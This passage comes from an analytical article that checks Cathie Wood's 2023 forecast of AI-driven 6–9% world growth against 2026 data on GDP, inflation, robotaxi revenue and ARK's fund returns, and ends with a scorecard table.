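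The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progress was rapid. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario includes much of the technology Wood predicted, although companies might be slow to adopt it. Economists still forecast growth of only 3.5%, and the experts as a whole about 4%. They disagreed much more about this scenario than in their main forecasts, and nobody has experience of such an economy. But the survey suggests that most experts would doubt Wood's growth forecast even if they shared her optimism about AI and robots.

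Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho lose if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, betting on fast growth pays off on average if its probability is above 20%.

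In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) put Moll's own stake at $80,000 against $20,000, the same odds. It listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those betting on fast growth and Robin Hanson among those betting against it. Hanson can consistently expect a new mode of growth within a century while doubting that it will begin by 2033. Wood's forecast is compatible with either side winning. Moll would win even if US output per person grew by 9% a year, the top of Wood's range for the world economy.

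## How was the forecast received, and how has it fared so far?

The talk drew little published criticism. Most critics have addressed ARK's annual reports and funds instead. In the talk, Wood acknowledged that investors thought ARK "a little crazy", but said her conviction had grown over the previous five years. AI had advanced faster than ARK expected, so ARK had raised its forecasts.

### Criticism of ARK's reports and funds

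In February 2024 the investment research firm Morningstar published *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook* (Johnson, 2024), a review of ARK's *Big Ideas 2024*. Johnson mostly poked fun at the report. He called ARK's view that curing all rare diseases would be valuable a "stunning statement of the obvious". Two of his objections have more substance. ARK had calculated that investors seeking the best return for their risk could have put 19.4% of their money into Bitcoin in 2023, while Morningstar has long argued that Bitcoin lacks intrinsic value. ARK also expected yearly electric car sales to rise from about 10 million in 2023 to 74 million in 2030, and Johnson doubted that rivals such as Rivian could repeat Tesla's success. He did not discuss the forecast of 7% economic growth, although it appeared in the same report.

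The performance of ARK's flagship fund, the ARK Innovation ETF, depends heavily on the dates chosen. It returned 10.4% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, according to Buyside Digest's *Hedge Fund Database* (2026), while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 2.3%. But the fund lost 2.5% from the start of 2026 to 13 November with dividends reinvested, according to the website Total Real Returns (2026). It was then 51% below its February 2021 peak and would have to double to regain it. By 27 November its loss for the year had reached 13.5% after inflation, according to the same site. Consumer prices had risen by only a few per cent, so most of the extra loss came from a further fall in the fund's price.

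These returns are weak evidence about economic growth. They depend on which shares Wood bought and what she paid for them, and the economy could grow by 7% a year while the profits went to companies she didn't invest in. They are better evidence about her forecast that disruptive innovation would gain 40% a year in value.

Wood's main defence is that ARK publishes its research, including its price targets. "We are in print," she told Morningstar's Valerio Baselli in early 2026 (Baselli, *Cathie Wood*). ARK forecast a Tesla share price of $2,600 in 2029; the price at the time was a little over $400. ARK deserves credit for publishing numbers that anyone can check so easily, which few investors do.

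She has also admitted mistakes. At the Milken Institute in May 2026, the moderator, James Mackintosh, introduced her as "the pinup for the 2021 bubble". According to the transcript, Wood replied that ARK's error in 2021 was not realising that the supply shock would last three years and hurt unit sales. This explanation fits ARK's method, because under Wright's law costs fall only as companies make more units. But by the same reasoning, ARK could blame almost any economic shock when a forecast runs late. When Baselli asked what was most likely to prove ARK wrong over five years, Wood named a deep recession, but said it would only delay the technologies and set up a "massive take off" afterwards.

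### The exchange at the Milken Institute

The May 2026 panel was the best direct test of Wood's economic argument. Wood predicted that real GDP growth would rise to 6–8% within five years and stay there, and that higher productivity would make inflation "break down". She said this was already visible in Truflation, a private measure of prices.

Mackintosh asked Austan Goolsbee of the Federal Reserve when he would cut interest rates if growth were 6% and prices were falling. Goolsbee said he would happily accept that outcome, but that its effect on inflation depends on whether people anticipate it.

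He illustrated this with the 1990s. Productivity began to rise before the official data showed it. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, inferred the rise from high profits and low inflation, and kept interest rates down. Companies could produce more, but households and investors had not yet raised their spending to match, so prices stayed under control. By 1999 the data showed the boom and everyone expected it to continue. Greenspan then worried that people were spending the gains before they arrived, and the Fed raised rates repeatedly.

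Goolsbee thinks the AI boom could resemble 1999. People who expect to be richer tend to spend more today. Companies build data centres because share prices are high, and shareholders spend some of their gains. If this spending comes before AI has made the economy more productive, demand exceeds supply and inflation rises. The Fed might then have to raise interest rates even if Wood is right about productivity in the long run.

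This is a strong objection to Wood's inflation forecast, though not to her growth forecast. It also means that the more people believe her, the less likely prices are to fall in the near term. When Mackintosh next called on her, Wood talked about whether AI was a bubble and did not answer Goolsbee's point.

Zoe Cruz, a former president of Morgan Stanley, added that markets were assuming capital would stay cheap and plentiful. If Goolsbee is right about interest rates, that assumption could fail, and the investment boom ARK is counting on would become more expensive to finance.

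Sebastian Mallaby's remark about soaring AI investment had prompted Wood's explanation of unit costs, but he was more worried about who would pay. He gave AI an A+ as a technology and a C- as a business. Only about 5% of OpenAI's roughly 900 million users were paying, and leaked documents suggested that the company expected to burn through $660 billion by 2030.

Wood replied that customers were quick to pay once the product was good enough. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion in December to $30 billion in April, and ARK's chief futurist was willing to pay $2,000 a month for AI tools that had started at $20. These figures are impressive evidence of demand, but they are still tiny compared with the world economy. Wood puts world GDP at about $130 trillion, so adding one percentage point to growth takes $1.3 trillion of extra output in a year, about 60 times the increase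 in Anthropic's revenue.

### Growth

World growth has not accelerated. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, and forecasts 3.4% for 2027. The IMF expects US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Hou (2026) in *IMF: global growth lowered to 3.1%, inflation risks reignite*, a Chinese-language report for the news site Yicai.

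The most encouraging figure for Wood comes from the United States, where the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at a rate of 5.8%, close to the bottom of Wood's range. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links this growth partly to AI and software investment.

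One quarter is a poor guide to a trend, though. Brown's chart shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), so a quarter at 4.3% is good but not unusual.

AI investment has added less to American growth than its size suggests, because companies import much of the equipment, as Econbrowser notes. This weakens Wood's forecast less than it may seem, because she was forecasting growth for the whole world, and American imports are other countries' exports. The IMF expects South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026, helped by foreign demand for its chips, as Hou reports. Even so, the boom has not lifted world growth above its usual 3% or so.

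Productivity shows some signs of rising. Goolsbee said in May that it had begun to accelerate in the US data, and the IMF lists it among the reasons for American growth. ARK forecast that knowledge workers would become four times as productive by 2030. That requires gains of about 22% a year from 2023, which would be easy to see in a third of the economy.

### Prices

Wood's forecast of falling prices has failed so far. US consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026 on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, according to Brown. That rate was rising and was already above the Fed's 2% goal. Three years earlier, Wood had criticised the Fed for raising interest rates. Brown thought strong growth might give it room to raise them again. The IMF expects world inflation to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 4.7% in 2026.

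Wood was partly right about inflation. She said in 2023 that the inflation caused by the pandemic was unwinding, and world inflation did decline steadily until the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy and food prices. A defender could reasonably say that this new supply shock has hidden the effect of technology, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because US inflation was 3.3% even without food and energy.

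Some of the pressure on prices may come from AI itself. According to Hou, the IMF found that the rapidly rising cost of memory chips was starting to raise the prices of goods in some advanced economies. Data centres use many of these chips, so this may be an early case of what Goolsbee described, where spending on AI raises prices before AI has made much else cheaper. But in the third quarter, when American growth was strongest, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1%, according to the BEA.

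### AI costs and robotaxis

Wood's claim that AI is getting much cheaper has held up best, although the figures come from ARK itself. ARK now estimates that training costs are falling by about 75% a year, slightly faster than the 70% in the talk. *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that ARK also cites falls of up to 99% a year, on some benchmarks, in the cost of using a model.

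Robotaxis are now a real business, but a tiny one compared with the $8–10 trillion Wood forecast. If Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, gave half a million rides a week at $20 each, it would take in about $0.5 billion a year, and $8 trillion is about 15,000 times that. Revenue would have to almost quadruple every year for seven years to reach $8 trillion by October 2033, the latest date Wood allowed. If the whole industry earned ten times as much as Waymo does in this example, its revenue would still have to nearly triple every year.

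Wood told Baselli that ARK had been "too aggressive" about robotaxis. She now blames regulation for the delay and considers the technology ready. But she repeated the forecast of $10 trillion within "the next 5 to 10 years", the same span she gave in 2023, which moves the deadline from 2028–2033 to 2031–2036.

She also expects Tesla to beat Waymo because its cars will be cheaper to run. Benedict Evans was unconvinced, joking at the Milken Institute that Tesla had been promising self-driving "next year" for 15 years.

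### The stock market

Wood's forecast for disruptive innovation is hard to check because ARK decides which companies count and no official statistic covers the category. At the forecast rate of 40% a year, its value should have grown from $13 trillion in 2023 to about $36 trillion by October 2026. The ARK Innovation ETF is an imperfect substitute, since it leaves out much of the value of private companies. According to Total Real Returns, the fund lost 2.7% in the twelve months to 13 November and has returned 12.4% a year since October 2014.

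It is also too early to judge Wood's claim that today's technology giants probably won't be the main winners. Newcomers have done very well. Mallaby said that OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at about $850 billion. Evans offered some support for Wood's reading of history, saying that most of the companies that made lasting fortunes from the internet were not the obvious winners of the late 1990s. But the same argument could count against OpenAI and Anthropic, because he expects AI models to become a commodity that earns its builders little profit.

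| Claim in the talk | Deadline | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training costs fall 70% a year | 2030 (ARK) | ARK estimates 75%; the cost of using AI falls even faster | On course, by ARK's own figures |
| Pandemic inflation is unwinding | None | It did, before energy and food prices rose again | Largely right |
| Falling prices | None | Prices up 3.8% in a year in the US and 4.7% worldwide | Failed so far |
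| World growth of 6–9% | None, but 2033 at the latest on her 5–10 years | 3.1% | Not yet due; no acceleration |
| Knowledge workers four times as productive | 2030 (ARK) | Some pickup in US productivity | Not yet due; far behind |
| Robotaxi revenue of $8–10 trillion | 2028–2033 | Wood admits ARK was too aggressive; half a million $20 rides a week would bring in $0.5 billion a year | Not yet due; far behind |
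| Disruptive innovation worth over $200 trillion | 2030 (ARK) | No independent count; ARK's main fund is down over the past year | Not yet due |
| Today's giants probably not the main winners | None | OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast | Too early to tell |

### Wood raises her forecast

On 29 August 2026, Wood suggested in a post on X that growth could be higher still. She wrote that the number of tokens (fragments of text) AI models process had grown 25-fold in a year, and that this was likely to push real GDP growth "toward double digit territory". She complained that many clients and companies "simply do not comprehend" this. Tiarsmith reports that Elon Musk replied, "You are right."

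BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) had put US growth in the second quarter at only 1.5%, and Tiarsmith cited that number to counter Wood's claim. The rebuttal was weak because Wood was predicting an acceleration and did not say when it would come. A month later, BEA's third estimate raised the figure to 2.2%.

The 25-fold increase is more open to criticism. It is ARK's own count, and according to ARK the cost of processing each token fell by more than 90% over the same period. If prices fell as much as costs, customers spent at most two and a half times as much as the year before. That is still very fast growth, but it started from a small base, and spending rather than the number of tokens determines their weight in GDP.

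The economist Xi Chunying argues in Huxiu's *AI Is Rewriting Economic Growth* (2026), an article in Chinese, that ten times as much text or code does not mean ten times as much output, because GDP measures the value that companies add. Xi notes that ARK assumes productivity growth of 5–7% a year, whereas American productivity grew by only about 3% a year even in the internet boom of 1995–2004. He expects US growth of 1.5–3% over the next year or two, and perhaps 4–5% within three to five years if companies reorganise their work around AI.

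Xi also worries that AI will draw capital away from other companies and slow the whole economy. This is less convincing, because moving money to where it earns more normally raises total output. The danger is mainly that investors have overestimated what AI will earn.

ARK's own numbers do not support double-digit growth either. Tiarsmith found that ARK's 2026 outlook combines productivity growth of 5–7% with labour-force growth of about 1%, which adds up to real growth of 6–8%. But ARK also forecasts nominal growth, which includes inflation, of 6–8%, so both can be right only if inflation averages about zero. *Big Ideas 2026* projects nominal growth of about 9%.

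Musk's later posts were also more cautious than his reply to Wood. On 18 September he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth to about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). By 30 September he was guessing that growth would be at least 50% higher than in 2026, or more than 3.3%, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. Either rate would be strong for the American economy but well below 10%.

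Moll and Imas published their case against double-digit growth eleven days after Wood's post, but do not mention her. They suggest that people in the AI industry may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy, which could well apply to Wood, an investor who tracks token use. They also point out that Anthropic's own economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They advise thinking about how rich a country would become before choosing a growth rate. At 10% a year, the American economy would be more than four times its present size in 15 years.

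However, ARK's original forecast now requires growth of about 10% a year. If the world economy grew by 3% in 2024, and by the IMF's figures of 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, it would have to grow by 9.9% a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach the size ARK predicted in January 2024. If the IMF is also right about 2027, growth would have to average about 12% a year from 2028 to 2030.
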